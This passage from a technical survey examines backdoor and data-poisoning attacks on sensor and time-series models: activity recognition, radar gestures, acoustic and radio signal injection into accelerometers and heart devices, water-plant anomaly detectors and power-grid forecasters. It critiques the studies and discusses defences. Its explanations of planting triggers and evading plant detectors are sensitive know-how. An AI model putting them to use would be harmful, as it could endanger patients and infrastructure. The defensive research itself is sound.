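Chathoth and Lee's generator computes its changes from the complete window, after the movement is over, so nobody could produce them by moving differently. The attacker instead needs software between the sensor and the classifier, and with that access could often replace the whole window with a genuine recording of the target activity. The generator would be more useful where the attacker has no suitable recording, or where the service checks that successive windows fit together.

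The synthetic-data attack also depends on software, although its descriptions refer to real movements. Briston and colleagues didn't test whether an older man's actual running activates the backdoor. If it does, users would set it off by accident.

The arm movement used as a trigger in BadHMP is the closest to something a person could do, but Xu and colleagues tested it only by editing motion-capture files. Their test inputs contained the same two-second arm movement as the poisoned training data, frame for frame. A person imitating it would start at a slightly different moment and hold the arm at a slightly different angle, and a camera-based system would add its own errors. Shifting the trigger by a few frames or adding a few centimetres of noise would give a first indication of how much imprecision the backdoor tolerates. Sound is another physical way to introduce a trigger, since it can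 make some accelerometers report false readings.

### Tests on new people

The gait experiment trained on 98 people and tested on 20 others. The standard UCI HAR split also separates people, with 21 volunteers for training and nine for testing, and Chathoth and Lee's window counts match it. But for their more realistic test with separate generator data, they divided the datasets again and do not say whether the same people appeared in more than one part.

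The tests of the synthetic-data attack provide almost no evidence of how it performs on new people. One person wore the sensors in the Skoda data, two people made the hand gestures and four took part in Opportunity. Briston and colleagues used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, but did not say that they kept the people in the two sets separate, which would have been impossible with Skoda's single wearer. Xu and colleagues followed an established split, which for Human3.6M tests on one actor who is absent from training. The federated experiment divided its data randomly among participants, so it also leaves open how its attack performs on new people.

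### Falls, rehabilitation and gait login

None of these experiments included falls. A backdoor could conceivably make a fall look like sitting down, and one dishonest contributor could have a large influence because fall datasets are small. *Privacy-Enhancing Fall Detection from Remote Sensor Data Using Multi-Party Computation* (2019) describes a detector trained on simulated falls by 15 volunteers, so each of them supplied about 7% of the data. It also describes a detector that applies fixed thresholds to acceleration over 0.8 seconds. Data poisoning cannot plant a backdoor in fixed thresholds, and a faint trigger would leave the jolt of a hard fall largely intact, so running such a detector alongside the classifier would be a useful check.

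*Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (Sah and Ghasemzadeh, 2020) lists patient rehabilitation among the uses of activity recognition. No backdoor study covered here used recordings from patients, whose movements may differ considerably from those of volunteers. The most likely harm from a false label is a misleading exercise record, which a therapist who regularly sees the patient might notice. A device that moves the patient's limbs, such as an exoskeleton, could do more direct harm if it relied on a backdoored motion predictor, but Xu and colleagues did not test such a device.

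The most direct evidence is on gait login, though it concerns adversarial examples. The generator succeeded in 90 to 91% of cases with either target label, so it could make the classifier accept a stranger as the owner. Even the lowest rate with separate data, 54%, would give an impostor a 79% chance of getting in within two attempts if the attempts were independent. An impostor may not even need to alter the data. *Treadmill Assisted Gait Spoofing (TAGS)* (2020) describes an attack in which a treadmill helps one person imitate another's walk. Also requiring a PIN before sensitive actions would limit the damage from either attack.

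## Physical tests: getting a trigger through a real sensor

Most of the researchers covered so far wrote their triggers into data files. An attacker without access to the data would have to cause a physical disturbance, such as a sound or a radio signal, that still resembles the trigger once the sensor has recorded it. Research on signal injection, or using physical means to make a sensor report a false reading, shows how closely an outsider can control some sensors. Only a few experiments have combined physical delivery with a backdoored model.

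### From the disturbance to the model

The sensing element converts a physical quantity into a voltage. In many accelerometers it is a tiny mass on springs, which moves most when shaken near its natural frequency. An amplifier increases the voltage, an analogue filter removes high frequencies, and a converter samples the result at regular intervals. Software may then resample the readings and normalise them, often by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation.

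Suppose an attacker shakes an accelerometer at 120 Hz with a height of 0.1 g, and the sensor has a first-order low-pass filter with a cut-off of $f_c = 40$ Hz. The filter multiplies the height of a wave of frequency $f$ by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(f/f_c)^2}}.$$

The filter reduces a 120 Hz wave to $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$ of its height, so only 0.032 g of a 0.1 g wave reaches the converter. A 5 Hz wave keeps 99% of its height. The filter also delays the 120 Hz wave by 72 degrees of its cycle and the 5 Hz wave by 7 degrees, so a trigger made of both waves changes shape as well as size.

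This filter also weakens and spreads out short pulses. A 2-millisecond pulse would alter a single reading in a file with 500 readings a second. After the filter, it reaches 40% of its original height, then fades to 24%, 14% and so on over the next few readings.

Sampling can move what remains to another frequency. At 100 readings a second, the 120 Hz wave appears in the data as a 20 Hz wave. Normalisation then makes the wave's size depend on the rest of the window. The 0.032 g wave has a normalised height of 0.06 if the wearer is moving and the readings have a standard deviation of 0.5 g. If the wearer is still and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 g, the height is about 1.05, about 17 times as large. Software that normalises with fixed values from the training data avoids this effect.

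Reducing a trigger to a third of its intended height can disable it, as largely happened with Meng and colleagues' narrow period pulse on speller errors. The attacker can compensate with a stronger disturbance, unless it overloads the amplifier. They can also put the filtered trigger into the training data, so that the model learns the signal the sensor will output, but this requires a similar sensor or a good simulation of one.

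### Sound and accelerometers

In *WALNUT*, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017) used sound to control MEMS accelerometers, the microscopic kind found in phones and watches. Sound at the right pitch moves the sensor's mass, adding a false acceleration to the true one. The tone is far above the frequencies of ordinary movement, so a good filter would remove it, but the researchers found two common flaws that let its effects through.

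Some sensors have a filter that doesn't block enough of the tone. If the tone completes a whole number of cycles between readings, each reading catches it at the same point in its cycle, and the tone looks like a constant acceleration. The attacker can then shape the output by varying the tone. The attack worked on 15 of 20 sensor models. It lasted only one or two seconds on sensors with slightly irregular sampling, but tens of seconds on those with precise sampling.

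The other flaw is an amplifier that cuts off the top and bottom of a large wave unequally, so the wave's average is no longer zero. A low-pass filter lets this constant offset through, and the attacker can change the offset by changing the sound's loudness. The flaw affected 13 of the 20 models and gave the attacker control for as long as the sound continued.

Trippel and colleagues used both methods to make the readings trace the letters of the word "WALNUT". They also made a motionless fitness tracker count about 2,100 false steps in 40 minutes, and steered a phone-controlled toy car by using the phone's own speaker to disturb its accelerometer. Neither the tracker nor the phone used a backdoored model.

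This is enough control for some triggers. An attack lasting one or two seconds would cover only part of a 2.56-second UCI HAR window, while the amplifier flaw would allow a trigger of any length. The sound's effect is added to the wearer's movement, so it suits a fixed added wave better than a patch that has to replace the readings. Sample-specific triggers are the least suitable, because an attacker outside the device cannot see the window.

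### Electromagnetic interference

Wires inside a sensor can act as antennas and pick up interference, which easily disturbs signals of only a few thousandths of a volt. In *Ghost Talk*, Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013) tested this on microphones and heart devices.

Radio interference can control a microphone's output precisely enough that a music-recognition service identified a song injected into a webcam. On a 0-to-1 scale of predicted speech intelligibility, injected audio averaged 0.72 across three devices, compared with 0.69 for audio played through a loudspeaker. The interference bypasses the microphone's mechanical parts and so avoids some of their distortion.

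Heart devices were harder to control because they filter out high frequencies. An attacker has to transmit at the same low frequencies as the heart signal, which requires more power or a shorter distance. Foo Kune and colleagues connected an ECG monitor to a patient simulator set to ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers without pumping. After they injected a regular heartbeat, the monitor reported a pulse of 66 beats a minute. The test favoured the attacker because two of the electrode leads were unattached and lay close to the antenna.

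They also tested three implantable defibrillators and a pacemaker. In open air, interference from up to a metre or two away stopped all four from pacing and made one defibrillator deliver a shock. It did not stop any of them from pacing when the device and its leads were submerged in salt water, which approximates the body. With only the lead tips submerged, or with one device implanted in an artificial body, the interference worked only within a few centimetres. They concluded that their results did not reveal an urgent public health risk.

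In the ECG case, an attacker who can replace a dangerous rhythm with a normal one does not need to poison the classifier, and the false pulse would also fool the heart-rate alarm. A backdoor is more useful to an attacker whose interference is too weak to hide the heartbeat but strong enough to carry a faint trigger. None of these experiments tested how much weaker the interference could be.

### Newer injection work and false data in transit

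Equipment still limits many attacks. *SoK: Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities*, a 2025 survey (not the healthcare survey called *SoK*), describes acoustic and radio attacks as typically short-range and dependent on bulky, expensive devices. According to the survey, many of these devices do more than the attack requires, and a phone or phone-sized radio could sometimes replace them.

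*SenTrojan* (2026) describes malicious circuits inside a sensor that make it respond to a crafted physical signal it previously resisted. Ordinary signal injection relies on a flaw that the sensor already has, and its effect is hard to sustain once the signal ends. The paper also calls the crafted signal a trigger, but the signal activates a circuit, not a rule that a model has learned. To deliver a backdoor trigger through such a sensor, an attacker would need to interfere with both the hardware and the model's training.

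An attacker between the sensor and the model avoids the analogue stages. Chathoth and Lee assume an attacker can access a phone's readings on their way to a cloud service, and Xiang and colleagues assume for BadTime that an attacker can tamper with meters. Such an attacker can write exact values, including a sample-specific trigger if there is time to compute it. Results from data files are therefore a reasonable guide to attacks in transit, apart from the effects of any later resampling or normalisation. They provide little evidence about attacks by sound or radio.

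### A metal plate and a radar

*Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition* (Bi, Singha and colleagues, 2025) reports the most complete physical test on a model that reads signals over time. The radar emits millimetre-wave radio signals and measures the reflections from a person making one of six hand gestures. Software turns each gesture into 32 frames, each a map of reflection strength by distance and angle. A convolutional network extracts features from each frame, and an LSTM processes the features in order.

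The trigger is a small aluminium plate that the attacker wears. The attacker supplies some of the training data and knows the model's design, but cannot change the model or the rest of the training data. Bi and colleagues first train a surrogate model, then use SHAP to find the frames that most affect its output. SHAP measures how much the output changes when a frame is added to different combinations of the other frames.

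A simulation of the radar then finds the best place for the plate in each frame, where it changes the network's features a lot but the map itself only a little. The attacker cannot move the plate from frame to frame, so they need a single position $g$. Bi and colleagues choose it by minimising $\sum_i \phi_i\|o_i-g\|^2$, where $o_i$ is the best position in frame $i$ and $\phi_i$ is that frame's importance. If the importances are all positive, the solution is the weighted average

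$$g = \frac{\sum_i \phi_i\,o_i}{\sum_i \phi_i}.$$

To make a poisoned training sample, the attacker replaces eight frames of a clean gesture with frames recorded while somebody wore the plate. The attacker assembles the sample on a computer, but the trigger frames come from a real radar. In the test, a person wears the plate for the whole gesture. The table gives averages over 30 training runs at an injection rate of 0.4.

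| Gesture and target label | Labelled as the target | Labelled wrongly in any way | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, target pull | Over 80% | About 90% | About 95% |
| Left swipe, target right swipe | Over 80% | About 90% | About 90% |
| Push, target right swipe | Over 60% | About 85% | Over 90% |
| Push, target anticlockwise turn | Over 70% | About 90% | Over 90% |

Before the attack, the system's accuracy was 99.4%. Bi and colleagues describe the attack as highly stealthy, but a drop of four points or more would be easy to measure on their test set of about 1,700 gestures. The 40% injection rate is also high for an attacker who is supposed to supply only a small part of the data, though Bi and colleagues do not say what it is a percentage of. If it is 40% of one gesture's samples, it is about 7% of the whole training set.

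Carefully choosing which frames to poison and where to place the plate made a large difference. The full method succeeded 84% of the time. Success fell to 66% with the plate in a worse position, 57% when the first eight frames were poisoned instead of the chosen ones, and 48% with both changes. Hiding the plate under clothing gave 82% success, a difference within the normal variation between runs. The best of the trained models also responded to the plate at every angle tested and at most distances, including some absent from the training data.

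Bi and colleagues recorded the clean training data in a hallway and carried out the attack in a classroom. The poisoned frames and the test gestures seem to come from the same series of recordings, with one performance in nine used for poisoning and the other eight for testing. So the model could have learned something about the classroom or the attacker's way of moving, as well as the plate. The software removes stationary reflections, which would reduce this problem but might not eliminate it.

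One reason to take this seriously is that the two plates gave nearly the same results, even though one had four times the area of the other and should reflect much more strongly. Perhaps the smaller plate was already large enough. Finding out would require having the same person make the same gestures in the classroom without the plate, and running the gestures with the plate through a clean model. Bi and colleagues report neither control. But the drop to 66% when the plate was in a worse position suggests that the plate contributes to the effect.

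### Event cameras, Wi-Fi and natural events

*Flashy Backdoor* (2024) tests more directly whether a trigger designed in a file works in the physical world. It attacks models that take input from an event camera, in which each pixel records an event when its brightness rises or falls. The output is a stream of events over time rather than whole pictures. The attacker trains the model with digital triggers and then uses real ones in front of the camera. The attack's success rate was nearly 100% in the best settings, compared with 9% for the baseline.

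The attack worked best when the digital trigger was about as long as the real one and included both rising and falling brightness, as most real triggers did. A less accurate copy could still install a backdoor, but the model sometimes failed to respond to the real trigger. As in the filter example, success depends on how closely the training data match what the sensor will record. The training data don't need to include a real trigger if the imitation is good enough.

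Wi-Fi activity recognition uses channel state information, which measures how a radio signal changes between transmitter and receiver, including changes caused by a person's movements. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (2026) argues that attackers can't realistically edit this information, as is commonly assumed, because the receiver calculates it internally. Its method instead alters the radio signal to stop a device from recognising people's activities without their consent. It works without access to the device's model or exact input, using recent channel measurements and a surrogate model. The attack uses adversarial examples against a normally trained model. There seems to be no published test of a backdoored Wi-Fi activity model with a physical trigger.

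An attacker could avoid the delivery problem by choosing a natural event that the sensor would record anyway, such as the vibration when a nearby machine starts. But the event would also occur in ordinary use, so the backdoor could activate at the wrong time, and a test set that included the event would expose the errors. None of the experiments on signal models covered here test this.

### How much of the chain researchers have tested

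The table lists results from physical tests alongside results from data files. The tasks and models differ, so the gaps between rows do not measure how much delivering the trigger physically reduces the attack's success.

| Signal | Trigger in the training data | Trigger in the test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar, hand gestures | Recorded with a plate, then spliced in | Plate worn by a person | 84% |
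| Event camera | Written into files | Real change in brightness | Nearly 100% at best |
| ECG, atrial fibrillation as target | Written into files | Written into files | 97.7% |
| EEG, speller errors | Written into files | Written into files | 90.8% |
| Motion sensors, car assembly | Generated by a diffusion model | Generated by a diffusion model | 90% |

Researchers have demonstrated the full attack, from physical trigger to backdoored model, in laboratories for radar gestures and event cameras, although the radar result needs better controls. For accelerometers and heart monitors, they have demonstrated signal injection and backdoors only separately. To combine the two, an attacker would have to poison the device's model and inject the trigger into its sensor accurately enough to activate the backdoor.

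### Shielding, filtering and sampling

A conductive shield reduces electromagnetic interference before it enters the circuit. Foo Kune and colleagues coated a webcam with conductive material, leaving large openings for its lens, buttons and microphone. The injected signal still fell by more than 40 decibels, so an attacker would need more than 10,000 times the power for the same effect. Measuring the difference between two wires that pick up similar interference reduced the injected signal on a heart lead by 30 decibels, a thousandfold drop in power.

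An analogue filter also reduced high-frequency interference by more than 40 decibels. It cannot remove interference at the frequencies the sensor needs to measure, which is why the heart devices remained vulnerable at close range. A shield against radio waves would not help against a metal plate in front of a radar, because the plate changes the reflections the radar is supposed to receive.

For accelerometers, Trippel and colleagues suggest foam to absorb sound, an amplifier that can handle larger waves and a filter that blocks more of the tone. They also tested two changes to the sampling. The first takes two readings half a cycle of the tone apart. These are $s+a$ and $s-a$, where $s$ is the true acceleration and $a$ is the false one, so their average is $s$. The second adds a random delay before each reading, so that the false part is as likely to be positive as negative. After averaging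 16 such readings, the remaining false part would typically be about 18% of the tone's height.

Both methods weakened the false signal considerably on the two sensors tested, but they cannot remove the constant offset from an overloaded amplifier. They also require software that controls when the sensor takes its readings, and many digital sensors set that timing internally.

A monitor for electromagnetic interference might miss a faint trigger. Foo Kune and colleagues measured interference as a ratio to its level in a quiet environment, and found that pacing stopped at ratios of 2.1 and above. Weaker interference would not set off an alarm set at that ratio, but it could still activate a backdoor.

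### Sensor fusion and authenticated readings

Combining several kinds of sensor can expose a false label, as in heart monitoring. A camera would show a push even if the radar classifier reported a pull. Bi and colleagues suggest adding a camera or lidar, but warn that these sensors are also vulnerable to physical backdoors. A single model trained on all the sensors could learn to follow a trigger in the radar data and ignore the camera, whereas separate models trained on separately collected data would give conflicting outputs, which could raise an alarm. Bi and colleagues also propose detecting metal reflectors and training on triggered samples with correct labels, but report no results for either.

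With authentication, the sensor usually attaches a cryptographic code to each reading so that the receiver can detect changes. This protects against false data inserted in transit, as long as the attacker doesn't have the key. It doesn't protect against sound or interference, because the sensor digitises the false signal and then attaches a valid code to it.

A device can check a physical signal by disturbing its surroundings and seeing whether the reading responds as it should. Foo Kune and colleagues propose this for pacemakers. Heart tissue cannot contract again for a short time after a beat, so the device sends a small pulse immediately after it senses a beat. If another beat follows the pulse, the sensed beat was probably false. A false beat escapes detection only if it falls within the resting period after a real one. With a resting period of 0.2 seconds and one heartbeat a second,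 the chance of this is 20% for one check and 0.8% for three independent checks, though the researchers note that repeated checks are not fully independent. They tested the idea only in a computer model of the heart. The check would also miss a faint backdoor trigger that leaves the real heartbeats in place, because the tissue would respond to the pulse as it does after any real beat.

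## Industrial tests: anomaly detectors, fault diagnosis and power-grid operation

An industrial plant may have dozens of sensors but few recordings of faults or attacks. Many monitoring models therefore learn only from normal operation, so an attacker has no labels to change. Other models, such as those that locate a broken power line, learn from labels, and forecasting models guide decisions about batteries and power purchases. Experiments on all three types of model use recordings or simulations of plants.

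### How a detector scores a window

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) describes a common detector design based on an autoencoder. The network compresses a window of readings into fewer numbers and rebuilds the window from them. It learns how the sensors usually vary together from training on normal operation, for example that a tank's level rises while the inlet valve is open. After training, it rebuilds normal windows accurately and unusual ones badly.

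At each moment $k$, the error is the largest difference between a sensor's reading $x_{k,i}$ and its rebuilt value $\hat x_{k,i}$. The detector raises an alarm if

$$\min_k \max_i |\hat x_{k,i} - x_{k,i}| > \tau,$$

where $k$ runs over the last few readings and $\tau$ is the threshold. The minimum means that every recent error has to exceed the threshold, so a brief spike does not cause a false alarm. Other detectors predict the next readings and score the prediction error in a similar way.

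Suppose a valve sticks and a tank's level reads 0.6 on a normalised scale. The detector predicts −0.3, so the fault scores 0.9, above the alarm threshold of 0.5. In a backdoored detector, a small trigger on another sensor changes the prediction to 0.4. The same fault now scores 0.2, so no alarm sounds. An attacker can also hide the fault without a trigger, by poisoning the detector until it scores the faulty readings as normal. The scores below illustrate the difference.

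| Window | Clean detector | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger | Poisoned to widen "normal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Stuck valve | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Plant operators who replay a recorded fault would discover the widened detector, because the fault no longer raises an alarm. The backdoored detector passes this test because it still raises the alarm.

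### Why the usual recipe fails without labels

The attacker in the hospital example relabelled the altered heartbeats, but an anomaly detector's training file has no labels, and every window in it counts as normal. If an attacker adds a trigger to normal windows, the detector only learns to accept the trigger, and if they add faulty windows without a trigger, it learns to accept a wider range of data as normal.

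Adding faulty windows that contain the trigger comes closer to a backdoor, but the effect can spread to faults without the trigger. The hospital's classifier learned to react only to the ripple because its training data included 300 unaltered abnormal beats. The detector has no such counterexamples, so once it can rebuild a triggered fault, it may rebuild the same fault nearly as well without the trigger.

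An attacker who controls training can avoid this by writing the desired scores into the loss. *BadSAD* (2024) does so for images. Its victim, DeepSAD, uses a network $\phi$ to map each image to a point and scores the image by its squared distance from a centre $c$. The attacker trains the model so that an abnormal image with the trigger, $X_t$, satisfies

$$\|\phi(X_t) - c\|^2 < \tau,$$

while the model still detects abnormal images without the trigger. The target is a range of scores instead of a class, and the same idea could apply to windows of sensor readings.

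### A backdoor in a water-network detector

Walita, Erba and colleagues (2023), in *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, planted a backdoor in this kind of detector by adding training data. Their trigger is a combination of actuator states, such as which pumps are running and which valves are open, that never occurs in the original training data. A plant with six on-off devices has 64 possible combinations, but normal operation may use only 20 of them. The attacker pairs an unused combination with genuine sensor readings and adds them to the training set. When the attacker later reports that combination, the detector classifies the plant as normal, whatever the sensors read.

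A plausible explanation is that the detector learns no physical link between the false pump-and-valve combination and the sensor readings. A low tank level normally conflicts with a pump that has been filling the tank for an hour. But if a combination appeared in the training data only alongside arbitrary readings, the detector has no basis for treating any tank level as inconsistent with it.

Walita and colleagues built five versions of the backdoor attack and tested them on 14 cyberattacks from BATADAL, a dataset of attacks on water distribution networks. Four versions worked, and the best could hide a cyberattack perfectly, with an average detection accuracy of 0.19. That figure depends on how much of the test data is normal, because a detector that always outputs "normal" is correct whenever the plant is operating normally.

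A simple defence against this trigger is to list the permitted actuator combinations from the control program and raise an alarm for any other. A list built from the training file could include the attacker's false combinations. The check would not stop an attacker who used a permitted but very rare combination.

Walita and colleagues expect vendors to train commercial detectors on process data from the customer's plant. A dishonest vendor, or someone who has broken into its systems, could then plant the backdoor before delivery.

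### Poisoning that widens what counts as normal

The attack by Kravchik and colleagues has no trigger. Plants change over time, so their operators may retrain the detector on recent data. The attacker controls a sensor and gradually moves its readings towards a planned false value. If the detector flags none of these small changes, the altered data enters the next round of training. Eventually the attacker can report that an overflowing tank is nearly empty without setting off an alarm.

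The attacker has a harder task than in many studies because the plant's controller receives the same false readings as the detector. However, Kravchik and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything about the detector, including its parameters and retraining schedule.

Kravchik and colleagues ran most of their tests on real data with SWaT, a dataset from a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. It contains seven days of normal readings and four days of attacks, with 51 sensors and actuators read once a second. They chose seven attacks that falsify a water level to make a tank overflow or run empty. They applied the same falsifications to normal recordings because they did not know the true levels during the original attacks.

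Two poisoning methods were tried on detectors with windows of 2, 10, 20 and 30 readings. The simpler method hid the planned attack in 25 of 28 tests. The other, which calculates how each change will affect training, hid it in 20. In a successful test, neither the attack nor normal operation raised an alarm.

*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), an earlier study, concluded instead that such detectors are hard to manipulate. Poisoning worked for only four of ten SWaT attacks, even after the false readings were made less extreme. The choice of attacks probably explains part of the disagreement, since most of the ten involve false readings far above anything in the training data. On artificial signals, Kravchik and colleagues also found that false values beyond the usual range were harder to hide than misplaced values within it.

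Another obstacle was the amount of poisoned data, which in many tests on artificial signals was several times larger than the original training set. A slow attack gives operators more time to notice it, and ordinary changes in the plant may undo its effect.

### Changes that make poisoning harder

Lowering the alarm threshold was effective against poisoning. In the main SWaT tests, which used a threshold of 0.2, one or two poisoned samples were enough to hide two gradual attacks. At 0.1, poisoning failed to hide one of these attacks whenever the window was longer than two readings. Kravchik and colleagues found that the threshold could be as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms.

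Longer windows also helped, but they made ordinary detection slightly worse. The F1 score on all SWaT attacks fell from 0.846 for single readings to between 0.824 and 0.831 for windows of 10 to 40 readings.

When two detectors with different window lengths ran together, the attacker had to satisfy both at once. For the larger of two planned attacks on artificial signals, the attacker needed eight samples to poison a short-window detector alone, five to poison a long-window detector alone, and 62 to poison both together.

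*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, a 2022 extension by Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, tested an attacker who designs the poison for the wrong model. When they gave a convolutional detector poison designed for an autoencoder, the detector still caught the attack in all 70 tests. However, the poison reduced both detectors' error scores by similar amounts, so the convolutional detector may have been protected only by its higher starting scores.

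Changing only the training algorithm gave less protection. The paper reports that poison transferred to two other algorithms in 40% and 28% of successful cases, but its table shows 13 and 9 successes out of 16, or 81% and 56%.

### A simulated plant that reacts

A false reading in a recorded dataset affects nothing else, but in a working plant the controller responds to it by opening or closing valves, which changes other readings and may expose the attack. Kravchik and colleagues tested this with the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. The version they used has 41 measurements, 20 controllers, and safety limits that shut the plant down.

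The attacker falsifies one sensor's readings and tries to force a shutdown elsewhere in the plant. The table shows how many alerts the detector raised for the same attack before and after poisoning.

| False reading | Alerts before poisoning | Alerts after poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reactant feed too high | 276 | 0 |
| Separator outflow too high | 349 | 71 |
| Separator outflow too low | 73 | 0 |
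| Separator outflow stuck at one value | 133 | 0 |

The 71 remaining alerts came immediately before the shutdown, too late to help. All four attacks therefore succeeded, but only after much extra work. The controllers corrected small disturbances, while large ones caused an immediate and obvious shutdown. The poisoning itself made shutdowns more likely, and the same false reading could stop the plant at one moment but not at another.

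Kravchik and colleagues trained additional models to predict how the plant would respond and when it would shut down. Their data for one attack contained 19,537 simulated cases. An attacker could not run that many trials on a real plant without being noticed, so they would need a simulator that matched it closely. The experiment shows that poisoning is possible in principle despite control loops, but harder than results from fixed recordings suggest.

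### Backdoors in fault diagnosis

Fault diagnosis identifies which fault has occurred. It usually needs labelled examples, so the ordinary backdoor method applies again. For example, an attacker could add a faint vibration to recordings of a damaged bearing and relabel them as normal. There seems to be no published backdoor experiment on bearings or motors, but *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2021) studies adversarial examples on the standard bearing dataset, from Case Western Reserve University. It uses vibration readings taken 12,000 times a second, with one normal class and nine faults that differ in size and location.

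Power systems have received more attention. Bai, Wang and Li (2022), in *Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization*, attacked models that identify which transmission line has failed. The data came from a simulated network with 68 buses, the points where lines meet. Each sample has one number per bus, calculated from the change in voltages when the fault occurs, so the model's input is a snapshot of the network rather than a time series. The model classifies each sample as normal operation or one of 86 fault locations.

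The trigger changes one of the 68 numbers. With 10% of the training data poisoned, each of three types of model assigned more than 98.4% of triggered samples to the chosen location. Clean accuracy fell by 0.04 points for a fully connected network, 1.81 for a convolutional one and 9.31 for a support vector machine.

Grid operators check whether their measurements agree with one another, so a false voltage alone may look like a broken meter. Bai and colleagues therefore require the trigger to obey electrical laws. If the attacker changes the estimated voltages by $\delta_v$, the power readings must change by about

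$$\delta_p = H\delta_v,$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how small voltage changes affect power flows. They explain how an attacker with access only to meters could meet this condition. But they report results only for the size of the change to the model's input, not for how many meters would have to change or how often the altered readings passed the grid's checks.

The training data is also small. If the 87 classes are about equally common, each has around 15 training samples, while the attacker gives the target label to about 131 more. Counting the labels would reveal that one line appears to fail nine or ten times as often as the rest. Spreading the attack over many locations would hide this, but the attacker could no longer force a single chosen output.

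Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) used a simulated 123-bus power distribution network in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*. Their model matches a graph of electrical readings to a written description of the grid's state, such as an overvoltage at a particular point. A second model generates the trigger, and the attacker trains both together. The poisoning is clean-label because the attacker adds triggers only to samples from the "no fault" class. After training, a trigger should make a real fault look like normal operation.

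The backdoor lowered accuracy on clean data from 0.87 to 0.84 and the F1 score from 0.88 to 0.84. With the trigger present, F1 scores for the fault classes fell as the attacker poisoned more data. Jean and Kuniyilh conclude that poisoning 10% of the data is enough. A low F1 score means the model missed faults, but not necessarily that it gave the attacker's chosen answer. Jean and Kuniyilh also report no test of the triggers on a clean model.

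Neither experiment tests what happens after the wrong diagnosis. A false location could send a repair crew to the wrong line, and a missed fault could leave damaged equipment in service. The harm would depend on whether protective relays, which measure current and voltage directly, had already disconnected the line.

### From a false forecast to a bad schedule

*Mind the Intention* traces how the model's error affects the operation of a power network. It claims to be the first to identify the backdoor threat to power-system operation. Bai and colleagues had already put a backdoor in a power-system model but did not measure its effect on operation.

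A distribution network delivers electricity to homes and businesses, and may contain solar panels, wind turbines, batteries and car chargers. In the simulation, a model forecasts their output and related quantities for the next 24 hours in 15-minute steps. An optimisation program makes a schedule from the forecast. The simulation then carries out that schedule with the actual solar and wind output and calculates the cost.

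A large forecast error can be harmless, depending on when it occurs. Suppose a model forecasts two megawatt-hours of solar power that never arrive. If replacement power costs $50 per megawatt-hour at midday and $200 in the evening, the error costs $100 at midday and $400 in the evening. BackTime, the attack by Lin and colleagues, is designed to make the forecast match a fixed curve, regardless of what the error would cost.

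GridTroj, the attack in *Mind the Intention*, chooses the curve for its effect on the schedule. It looks for the part of the day when a false forecast would do the most damage, then starts from a real output curve that would be costly at that time. It also chooses which variables to alter, using three of the seven in the tests. The measure of damage is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{J - J^*}{J^*},$$

where $J$ is the result of following the forecast and $J^*$ is the best result possible with perfect knowledge of the day.

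The tests covered three tasks. In voltage control, the goal is to limit power losses and keep voltages within 5% of their nominal level. In economic dispatch, it is to minimise the cost of operating the network, including batteries and purchased power. The combined task adds car-charging scheduling to both. The gaps in the table are averages over four simulated networks with 13 to 123 buses, with 200 scenarios for each task and network.

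| Task | Clean forecaster | BackTime | BadTime | GridTroj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 11.0% | 46.2% | 59.9% | 87.3% |
| Economic dispatch | 1.3% | 13.3% | 15.0% | 18.5% |
| Combined | 3.1% | 17.2% | 19.9% | 27.8% |

GridTroj did the most damage on every task and network, but BadTime caused 64 to 80% as much once the clean forecaster's gap is subtracted from both. An attacker can therefore do considerable harm without knowing how the network uses the forecast. These results do not support the claim in *Mind the Intention* that BackTime and BadTime often fail to disrupt operations meaningfully.

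GridTroj benefits from knowing the schedule. When the researchers removed the part that plans around it, GridTroj's gap on the combined task fell from 27.8% to 17.7%, almost the same as BackTime's. The timing and shape of the false curve generally mattered more than the choice of variables.

Most of the damage was economic. The share of voltages outside the permitted range stayed below 1%, rising from 0.12% with the clean forecaster to 0.80% with GridTroj in voltage control, and from 0.14% to 0.48% in the combined task. The 87.3% gap in voltage control is in the sum of power losses and a penalty for bad voltages, so it does not mean that spending rose by 87.3%.

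In one example on the 33-bus network, the backdoored model forecasts too much solar power, so the schedule does not charge the batteries enough in advance. By evening, the network has to buy expensive power and interrupt car charging. The settings of the transformer and capacitors, which control voltage, do not change. If the network cannot limit car charging in real time, the optimisation program finds no schedule that meets all the constraints. That would be a serious warning for an operator, but the simulation does not show that a blackout would follow.

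*Mind the Intention* leaves the attacker's access unclear. It describes an attacker who cannot see the forecaster's design, parameters or training, but its method repeatedly updates the forecaster and trigger generator together. This requires control over training unless the attacker uses a surrogate forecaster. The paper gives no separate results for a victim who trains a new model on the poisoned data. By analogy with the benchmark attacks, that model's forecasts would probably be harder to manipulate.

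The comparison with older cost-based attacks is also weak. GridTroj used PatchTST, a modern transformer, while the two older methods used linear regression and an LSTM. The older methods' smaller gaps may be due to their forecasting models as much as to the attacks.

Two anomaly detectors did no better than chance at spotting GridTroj's poisoned data, as in earlier stealth tests. Basic physical checks were more useful against the other attacks, because BackTime and BadTime sometimes produced solar power at night or wind power that didn't match the wind speed. GridTroj caused almost no such errors because its design includes physical limits.

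### Operators, interlocks, meters and retraining

The power-grid simulation fixes the car-charging plan and several other decisions a day ahead. In practice, operators may notice by mid-morning that solar output is below the model's forecast and revise the evening schedule. A second forecast from an independent weather service could expose the error earlier. GridTroj bases its false curve on real output, so the curve might look reasonable on its own, but it would still conflict with a forecast of heavy cloud.

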